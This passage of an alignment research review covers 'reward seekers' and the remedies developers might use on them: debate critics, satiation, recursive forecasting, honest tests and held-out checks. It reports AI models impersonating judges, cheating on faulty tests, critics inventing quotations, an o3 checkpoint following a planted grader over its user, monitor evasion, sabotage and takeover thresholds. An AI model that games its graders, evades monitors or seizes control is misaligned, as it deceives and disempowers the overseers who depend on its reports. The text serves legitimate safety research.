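Those studies measured how well judges did with help, but a judge that does well on ordinary answers may fail once a model has trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was one minus that share.

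The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of training, so they could see when the solver's reward stopped matching its accuracy. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of the solver's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

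| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows. Avoiding the later decline may matter more than this modest gain, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

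The critic also hacked its reward. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the damage. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack its judge unless developers restrict it.

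They also tried having the judge compare two solutions, and the solver learned to hack this judge even faster. Rosu and Wang found the opposite with their auditing model, where comparisons were harder to game than separate scores. Success on one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict success on another, and nobody has yet shown that training with a critic works on tasks with no correct answer to compare against.

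### Checking the parts

Another approach is to break a task into parts that people can check. Suppose developers want to know whether a monitoring system would catch a model that sabotages code. They could ask whether the experiment ran as described, whether the statistics are right, and whether the simulated sabotage resembles the real thing. A reviewer can settle the first two questions, but the third is what made the whole task hard.

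Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute accept that breaking a task into parts is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research. They also see a problem with recombining the parts. Methods such as debate usually treat a claim as a chain of deductions, so one faulty step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain judgements, which may all be wrong for the same reason.

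The ten papers that share one theory have this problem, and checking each one perfectly on its own would not solve it. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them look related.

An agent could pick out a few key studies for people to combine, but their conclusions would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. These studies would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would give people less to read, but if the original conclusions all rested on the same false theory, new studies based on that theory could still get an excellent score.

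### A few hundred careful grades

Some developers may already have experts who can grade difficult work properly, but only slowly. Suppose these experts have 1,000 hours. They could spend six minutes on each of 10,000 research reports, or five hours on each of 200. Two hundred examples would usually be too few to teach a model how to do research. But if Mallen is right about how quickly a reward seeker responds to a changed reward, 200 may be enough to redirect one, because it would mainly have to learn that graders now rerun the analysis and read the code.

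Writing for Redwood Research, he recommends concentrating the best grading near the end of training, in areas such as safety research. If the six-minute reviews came afterwards, they could teach the model that a polished summary is enough after all.

Nobody has reported testing this on a reward seeker. In the closest experiment, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise far less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty, but it learned this from thousands of invented documents rather than from a few careful grades.

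The model might also learn something narrower than developers intend. If all 200 reports concern monitoring systems, it may learn that experts check only reports on that topic. Five hours may still be too little time to judge a report correctly. And if the experts share a mistaken view of what a good experiment looks like, a reward seeker will learn to satisfy that view as quickly as it would a correct one.

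### Telling the model how it will be scored

Developers could do without even those 200 grades if the model relied on a written description of the scoring rule. Training gives models good reason not to rely on such descriptions, because many training tasks involve invented users and problems. Redwood Research suggests reserving part of the prompt for truthful statements, then occasionally changing or even reversing the reward during training and announcing the change in that part. A model that acted on the announcement would then score better than one that followed its habits.

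The description also has to name something the model thinks developers can measure. A promise to reward correct conclusions about the next model's safety gives a reward seeker little direction if it knows that nobody can tell which conclusions are correct.

Developers may therefore be tempted to exaggerate how thoroughly they will grade a model's work. In one related method, they train a model under many graders, each described in the prompt, so that it learns to adapt its work to the description. After training, they would describe a grader they could never provide, such as a person who spends 100,000 hours reviewing one piece of work. A pure reward seeker would work harder only if it expected that review to happen, so the method would work on such a model only if the model falsely believed the description.

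Suppose that in the ten-hour example, real work earns its full value if it is thoroughly checked and earns nothing if it isn't. The model will then do real work as long as it believes the chance of a check is above 40 per cent. Developers could achieve this honestly by announcing that they will check half of all reports and then doing so. If they announced that they would check every report and then checked none, a model that found out would have reason to doubt their true announcements too.

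Training can also gradually override instructions that conflict with the reward. Kenton and colleagues told some of their critics to confirm correct solutions, but still rewarded them only when the solver lost. These critics often conceded at first, but by the end they rarely did and behaved just like critics that had been told to attack. Although the instruction didn't describe the scoring rule, training would presumably override a false description of the rule too, if the model kept learning from its real rewards.

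### Rewarding a forecast before the outcome is known

Some work can only be judged months after it is done, but a reward seeker with a short episode doesn't care about a reward that arrives that late. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) describes a way around this, which is mostly Mallen's idea. The model makes a series of forecasts and is rewarded for how well each one predicts the next. Only the reward for the last forecast has to wait for the outcome.

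Arun's example is an election, but the method could also apply to a monitoring system that outside auditors will examine in April. Each month, developers ask the model how likely the auditors are to find a serious flaw. They penalize the model by the square of the difference between each forecast and the next.

| Month | Forecast | What developers compare it with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | February's forecast, 70% | 0.01 |
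| February | 70% | March's forecast, 90% | 0.04 |
| March | 90% | The audit, which finds a flaw (100%) | 0.01 |

Suppose that in January the model assigns equal probability to its February forecast being 70 or 50 per cent, depending on what it learns by then. If it forecasts 60 per cent now, its penalty will be 0.01 either way. If it forecasts 90 per cent because a bold forecast sounds impressive, the penalty will be 0.04 or 0.16, an average of 0.10. Its average penalty is therefore lowest when it gives its honest expectation.

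We can see why this leads to the truth by working backwards. Developers will compare the March forecast with the audit, so the model does best by being honest in March. In February, the model has to predict an honest March forecast, and the best prediction of a later honest estimate is an honest estimate now. The same applies to January. Developers can use the January forecast immediately, as long as the model believes they will carry out the later steps.

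Without the final comparison, the model could forecast 50 per cent every month and never be penalised. Even with it, consistent biases can add up. If the model adds three points of optimism to each forecast and expects its later selves to do the same, the first forecast in a chain of three will be nine points too high. Arun expects training on the penalties to correct this, because each biased forecast fails to match the next one.

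More seriously, the final measurement may be wrong. Arun imagines asking which auditing technique will work best and settling the question by how often each one catches models that researchers have deliberately made faulty. A reward seeker would recommend the technique that does best on those models, even if it expected that technique to miss real faults. If developers then trained another model to make the forecasts look favourable, that model would have a reason to tamper with the measurement. Redwood Research advises against making long-term measurements the main source of reward, partly because gaming them could have worse consequences.

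Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If several AI companies learn that their rivals will probably speed up, each may speed up in response. Arun suggests using the method for events that the forecast won't much affect and that will happen well before any AI could seize control of the rewards. He reports no experiments. The method also can't help with questions that no later event will settle, including some conceptual questions in alignment research.

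### Promising full marks

Developers could instead stop using reward to direct the hard-to-check work. If a model will get full marks whatever it does, it gains nothing by making bad work look good and can act on its other motives. Mallen calls this satiation and compares it to feeding a hungry dog.

In the ten-hour example, the model would gain nothing from presentation under this promise, so even a slight concern for quality would be enough to make it spend all ten hours on real work. But like a fixed wage, the promise would give a pure reward seeker no reason to work, so satiation can help only if the model also has other motives.

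*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a way to satisfy such preferences. Developers first look for a benefit that the model values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever easily provided thing it wants most. They then give it that benefit after every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They may add a small bonus for good work so that the model keeps trying, but the bonus gives it some reason to game the grader again.

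Finding out what a model wants may be difficult. Mallen tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, offering to donate money to charity. The model reluctantly chose a $50 donation in one attempt, with $5 more if it completed the task, and refused to choose in the other. It generally denied having such preferences, perhaps because it thought developers would disapprove of them.

The first experiments appeared in May 2026 in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*. The researchers wanted a model to have a drive for high scores that they could later satisfy, so they began by training Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about an AI with such a drive. The rest of the experiment had three steps:

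1. As a warm start, they trained the model on 200 programming problems with worked reasoning. In these examples the model had no promise of full marks, noticed that an honest solution would fail a faulty test, and cheated to get the score.
2. They then used reinforcement learning on 93 harder problems. Each had one wrong test, so a correct program earned nothing. The model could see the tests and get full marks by writing the expected answers into its code.
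3. Finally, they gave it ten new problems of the same kind and told it that its score would be 1 regardless of what it did.

In the last step, the model cheated about 10 per cent of the time. Without the warm start, it cheated about 100 per cent of the time, so the promise made no difference. Inoculation prompting, tested on models that had no preparatory training, left the rate at about 50 per cent when the prompt gave general permission to cheat and near zero when it named the exact trick.

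The success is striking because the warm start contained no examples of the model behaving well after a promise of full marks. But the warm start taught the model the same type of cheating that reinforcement learning later rewarded, and developers will not usually know in advance which tricks a model will find. The warm start may also have worked simply by leaving less for reinforcement learning to change. Before that stage began, the model already cheated about 40 per cent of the time without the promise and almost never with it.

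The model had not fully acquired the intended drive either. Without the promise, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. Since every training problem was faulty, the experiment couldn't show whether satiation preserves useful skills. A model that learned to try hard for a score might stop trying once the score is certain.

Even if the promise works, the outcome depends on which motives remain. If reward seeking accounts for nine-tenths of a model's motivation and a desire for power for the rest, satisfying the reward seeking leaves the desire for power to drive the model's behavior. Such a model would still avoid getting caught, because it would lose its reward, but its research could be worse than a reward seeker's. Satiation also wouldn't change habits such as using the exit command. The researchers suggest repeating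 the experiment with a warm start on easily detected cheating, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards harder-to-detect cheating. This would be much closer to the problem of hard-to-check work.

### Using up a held-out check

Developers who try any of these remedies need a way to tell whether the work has really improved. They can use a held-out check, such as the correct answers that Kenton and colleagues kept out of training, because the model has had no chance to adapt to it. The same check would also make a good reward, but using it as one would let the model adapt to it.

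Suppose a model writes 100 research reports, of which 50 are sound and 50 hide a serious gap. A held-out check finds the gap in 40 of the bad reports and flags none of the sound ones. Sixty reports pass, and 50 of them, or 83 per cent, are sound. Developers then train the model to pass the check. Suppose it learns to do the missing work in 20 of the 40 reports that failed, and to hide the gap better in the other 20.

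| | Before training on the check | After training on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports | 50 | 70 |
| Reports with a hidden gap | 50 | 30 |
| Reports that pass | 60 | 100 |
| Share of passing reports that are sound | 83% | 70% |

The work has improved, but the check can no longer find any of the 30 bad reports. A developer who went by the pass rate would think the problem had disappeared.

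This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive the check, because training reinforces whatever passes. A reward seeker may speed up the loss, since it can work out what the check detects and apply that knowledge to reports unlike any it has trained on. Redwood Research expects the same problem with monitors that watch a model in use. If developers train against everything a monitor catches, the model learns which actions the monitor misses.

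Developers can also make a check less reliable without ever including it in the reward. If they retrain whenever a model fails and release the first version that passes, they are selecting for models that pass, whatever the reason. The check loses reliability more slowly than it would under direct training, because each test gives developers only a little information, but the loss grows with every attempt.

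Developers could keep several checks and use only some of them for training. They might train on 150 of the 200 reports that experts graded for five hours each, and keep the other 50 to test the result. The 50 would show whether the model had learned to satisfy these experts on new reports. They would not reveal an error that all the experts shared, because the same error would affect both sets of grades. To find a shared error, developers would need a check that fails in different ways, and on the hardest tasks they may have only one good check.

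## Where reward seekers remain easier to direct

Developers who have at most one good check need to know which motive does the least harm when checking fails. The case for reward seekers began as a comparison with schemers. The case changes when they are compared with a proxy pursuer or an intended-goal model, and every comparison depends on whether anyone can check the work.

### Carelessness and sabotage

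A reward seeker and a schemer will often perform equally well on work that people can check. Holden Karnofsky's *3 levels of threat obfuscation* gives the example of finding security holes so that developers can close them. Closing the holes would hurt a schemer that hoped to use them later, but developers can recognise a hole once a model reports it, so they can use training to push even a schemer to find more.

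The pressure fails if the schemer never reports a hole, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Developers who couldn't have found the hole themselves won't know that the model is holding back. Carlsmith discusses this as "exploration hacking". A reward seeker has no motive to do this, and a cautious schemer might avoid it too, since developers who caught a schemer could study it and show others that the danger was real.

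The reward seeker's advantage over a schemer may be larger when one copy of a model monitors another, since a reward seeker will readily report attacks by its copies and a schemer might let them through. Redwood Research adds that developers could train a reward seeker to invent attacks that fool the monitor, then use those attacks to improve the monitor. A schemer might deliberately invent weak attacks. However, a reward-seeking monitor has no reason to warn developers about an attack so subtle that they wouldn't recognise it even after a warning.

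On work that is hard to check, a reward seeker is likely to be careless, but a schemer may sabotage the work. Suppose that each model reviews a monitoring system with 100 possible gaps. The reward seeker closes only the gaps that its graders might notice and leaves 20 open. The schemer closes 99 and leaves one that its copies will know how to find. The schemer leaves far fewer gaps, but a copy of it will get past the system it reviewed every time, while an attacker that tries one of the 100 at random will get past the reward seeker's system 20 per cent of the time.

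The difference shrinks if attackers can keep trying. An attacker that tests five different gaps before anyone notices has about a 68 per cent chance of getting past the careless review. Carelessness is much safer than sabotage only while capable attackers are rare or have few attempts.

A model may also want both reward and long-term power. Redwood Research thinks that even a small desire for long-term power could lead a model that mainly seeks reward to commit substantial sabotage, because it would lose almost no reward by doing so when it is unlikely to be noticed. Work that is hard to check offers many chances for this. The faults that Greenblatt described in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* looked careless rather than malicious, so the comparison with sabotage is still mostly theoretical.

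### Honest tests

Developers can benefit from a reward seeker's predictability only if they know that their model is a reward seeker. One way to check is an honest test, an idea Carlsmith credits to Karnofsky, which gives the model a real chance to earn high reward by misbehaving. A trap instead deceives the model, for example with a fake chance to escape, and a capable model might recognise the trick.

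An honest test could work like this:

1. Developers put a copy of the model in an isolated computing environment where it can do no damage.
2. They give it control over the process that sets its reward.
3. They tell it truthfully that it can keep whatever reward it takes, and that they won't train it to stop taking it.
4. They watch what it does.

A pure reward seeker that believes the offer will give itself the maximum reward. It may realise that developers will then decide not to release it, but it doesn't care what happens after the episode. A proxy pursuer will use its new freedom to get whatever it values. An intended-goal model will leave the reward alone if developers have said they prefer this.

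Getting a schemer to reveal itself is harder. Developers don't know what it wants, so Carlsmith suggests offering it something flexible, such as a secure set of computers to use as it likes. The schemer may have no use for them, or may prefer to wait.

The test also depends on whether the model trusts the offer. Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.8 for behaving well and 1 for taking control, but suspects that developers will interrupt it and give it 0 if it tries. It will expect a higher reward from taking control only if it thinks the offer is more than 80 per cent likely to be real. A reward seeker that puts the chance at 70 per cent will behave well, and developers could mistake it for an intended-goal model.

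Models have good reason to be suspicious of people's offers. Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that people have already made false offers to AI models. Like Mallen, he recommends reserving one channel of communication for truthful statements. Even that may not convince a model that looks for tests everywhere, as GPT-5.5 did when it treated a conflict between grader and user as a test.

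Developers can ruin an honest test by training against its results, because a reward seeker that loses reward for accepting the test's offer may simply learn that such offers are false. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* describes a slower failure, in which developers discover misbehaviour in an audit long after the episode and go back to train against it. This teaches the model to think about future audits, and it may then try to avoid or manipulate them and come to resemble a schemer. Redwood Research expects competition to make this mistake tempting, because a company that doesn't train against the warning signs must either release a model it knows to be misaligned or fall behind.

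The test can also miss important motives. A model that wants influence in deployment will refuse the reward to avoid being replaced, and so will look well behaved. A reward seeker with a small desire for power will probably accept the reward, because it outweighs that desire. Developers will then correctly identify the model's main motive but miss the one that might lead to sabotage.

### Old habits and new targets

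Proxy pursuers are easier to expose than reward seekers. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model has learned to follow its curiosity even when this is harmful or dishonest. If the model cares only about the current episode, it will follow its curiosity in a test even when it knows it will lose reward, so developers can expose it without convincing it of anything.

Developers will find a proxy pursuer harder to redirect than a reward seeker, as they did with the model that kept padding its references. This is a clear disadvantage on checkable work, but on hard-to-check work the proxy pursuer's old habit may be better than the reward seeker's new target.

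Suppose a model trained on programming has come to value rerunning every result before reporting it. Developers then move it to safety research, where the grader reads only the summary. A reward seeker would stop rerunning experiments, but this proxy pursuer would continue. If the model had come to value long reports, though, it would keep writing them for a grader who wanted short ones. A reward seeker would write short ones, so it would be easier to direct.

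A fixed fault is also easier to correct for. Suppose a proxy pursuer's water forecasts are always 20 per cent too high because it favours large numbers. Developers can discover this by testing it on towns whose later water use they already know, then divide its other forecasts by 1.2. A reward seeker may forecast carefully for those towns and carelessly for the rest, because it expects developers to check only the known towns against records. A correction based on the known towns would then be wrong for the others.

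Redwood Research suspects that models driven by habits of this kind are less dangerous than reward seekers, because they are less ambitious and less likely to act coherently in unusual circumstances. But a proxy pursuer that wants to satisfy its curiosity for all time, not just in the current episode, might have reason to hide that goal until it had more power.

### How sure developers have to be

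An intended-goal model would do better than a reward seeker on hard-to-check work, but developers can't be certain that they have one. Let p be the probability that a model they believe to have the intended goal really has it. In the ten-hour example, good work is worth 10. If the developers are wrong about the model, suppose that using it causes a loss of L instead. The average value of using it is

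10p − L(1 − p).

Let R be the value of a reward seeker's work on the same task. The two choices are equally good when

p = (R + L) / (10 + L).

On easy-to-check tasks, the reward seeker spends all ten hours on real work, so R is 10 and the break-even probability is 1. The other model can at best match it, and does worse on average if there is any chance of a loss. On hard-to-check tasks, the reward seeker spends its time on presentation, so R is 0 if its report is merely useless and negative if the report misleads people.

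| Value of the reward seeker's work (R) | Break-even p if L = 10 | Break-even p if L = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, easy to check | 100% | 100% |
| 5, partly checkable | 75% | 95% |
| 0, useless but harmless | 50% | 90% |
| −10, misleading | 0% | 80% |

Developers can also leave the task undone or give it to people. If doing without AI is worth 0, a reward seeker is never better than doing without on the hard-to-check tasks in the last two rows. When the reward seeker's work is misleading and L is 90, a model believed to have the intended goal is better than the reward seeker if p is above 80 per cent, but developers should use it only if p is above 90 per cent, and otherwise use neither.

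Such a high probability may be hard to reach. In the earlier example of a test that exposed most reward seekers, about 65 per cent of the models that passed had the intended goal, 13 per cent were reward seekers and 22 per cent were schemers. If the reward seekers' work is worthless but harmless, using a model that passed is worthwhile on average only if a schemer would cause a loss of less than 30, three times the value of good work. The loss might be that small for a water forecast, but is unlikely to be for an assessment that decides whether a company releases a far more powerful model.

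The calculation so far has assumed that developers are certain about the reward seeker. Let q be the probability that a supposed reward seeker really is one, and suppose that being wrong about it would also mean a loss of L. On checkable work, both models are worth 10 if developers are right about them, so developers should choose whichever motive they are surer of. Honest tests could make q higher than p, which is a good reason to prefer reward seekers for checkable work. On hard-to-check work, a reward seeker does nothing useful even if q is 1.

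The formula does not determine p, and experiments have shown little about whether good motives carry over to work that nobody can grade, so any estimate of p for such work is largely a guess.

The table below compares a reward seeker with each alternative, assuming the reward seeker trusts what developers tell it about the reward and cannot seize control of the reward.

| Type of work | Compared with a schemer | Compared with a proxy pursuer | Compared with a model believed to have the intended goal |
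|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Better, because it has no reason to hold back | Better, because it follows a corrected reward | Better if developers are surer of its motive |
| Checked thoroughly but only sometimes | Better if it expects enough checks | Usually better, because it responds to announced checks | Depends on how often it expects checks, and on p |
| Hard to check | Less dangerous, but of little use | Better or worse, depending on the old habit and the new grader | Worse if p is high; if p is low, developers should use neither |

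Better grading can move a task up the table, for example when a critic makes errors easier for a judge to find.

### When someone else promises the reward

A reward-seeking model may follow anyone who seems able to provide reward. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The input also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But an outsider who could insert a similar block might be able to redirect such a model without access to its training.

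Redwood Research worries most about offers made when the stakes are high. If one copy of a model developed a desire for power, it could promise the other copies high reward for their help, perhaps through a memory they all share. The promise would be believable if a takeover looked possible, because giving a model a high score takes almost no resources. A model might not even need a message from an outsider, because it might work out for itself that whoever ends up in power could retroactively reward those who had helped.

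If a model seeks nothing beyond full marks, outsiders cannot offer it more than its developers can. Its choice then depends on whose promise it considers more likely to be kept. For example, it will side with an intruder if it thinks the intruder is 80 per cent likely to keep a promise and its developers only 70 per cent. For a model that always seeks more reward, Carlsmith warns of a "bidding war" that would increase the reward needed to secure its cooperation. An intended-goal model would have no use for an outsider's offer of reward.

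Redwood Research suggests a training method that might produce a model that responds only to incentives from its developers. The developers would train copies of a model in situations that look identical but have rewards designed by different people, then deploy only the copy trained on their own rewards. Redwood Research's account of the method includes no experiments.

### What alignment training teaches a reward seeker

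Developers could accept reward seeking for now and plan to replace it with better motives later. But Højmark and colleagues warn that because alignment training also uses rewards, it may only teach the model what graders want in particular settings.

Suppose developers penalise a model for exaggerating in customer support chats. An intended-goal model that had picked up this habit might learn to be more honest everywhere. A reward seeker might learn only that people who grade chats dislike exaggeration, and keep overselling its research. Developers could penalise exaggeration in research too, but only where they noticed it.

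The usual remedy for a model with the wrong goal is to train it on situations where that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. This works badly against reward seeking, because a reward seeker that understands its grader earns full reward whether or not the grader judges the situation correctly.

Researchers do not yet know how strong this resistance is in practice, or whether models become harder to align as they seek reward more strongly. Højmark and colleagues call the experimental support for the resistance preliminary.

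Evidence from inside models may help show whether a model's honesty depends on a grader. Højmark and colleagues report two findings from Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Researchers could repeat this suppression after alignment training. If the model then became less honest, its honesty probably depended at least partly on the grader. Suppression might also damage other parts of the model, so researchers would need to check that its general abilities had survived.

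### Taking the reward by force

A reward seeker follows directions only while that is the best way to get reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives a rough condition for when it would stop. Suppose developers have promised a model 99 per cent of the reward it could get by seizing control, and the model thinks there is a 90 per cent chance they will keep the promise. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it would expect more reward from trying to seize control only if its chance of success were above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent.

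Ordinary grading gives developers less protection. If a model expects to earn half marks for its work, rebellion offers a higher expected reward once its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Strict or unpredictable graders could therefore make rebellion more attractive, even if they also improve the work. A model may also overestimate its chances and rebel too early.

Redwood Research suggests giving reward seekers small tasks, such as improving one part of a training method on a limited budget, instead of asking one model to advance AI as a whole, because a short episode leaves little time for a takeover. However, models working for separate rewards may cooperate less well on the larger project.

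Mallen partly shares other people's doubt that a model would take over the world for the sake of a score, since the goal is so modest. But he thinks a sufficiently capable model might find it safer to control its own reward than to rely on people during rapid and chaotic change. Years of Potemkin work could make it easier for the model to take control, because developers would no longer understand what was happening inside their own company. He concludes that developers must eventually find a way to avoid giving models such motives, because a vastly superhuman reward seeker would probably not stay under their control.
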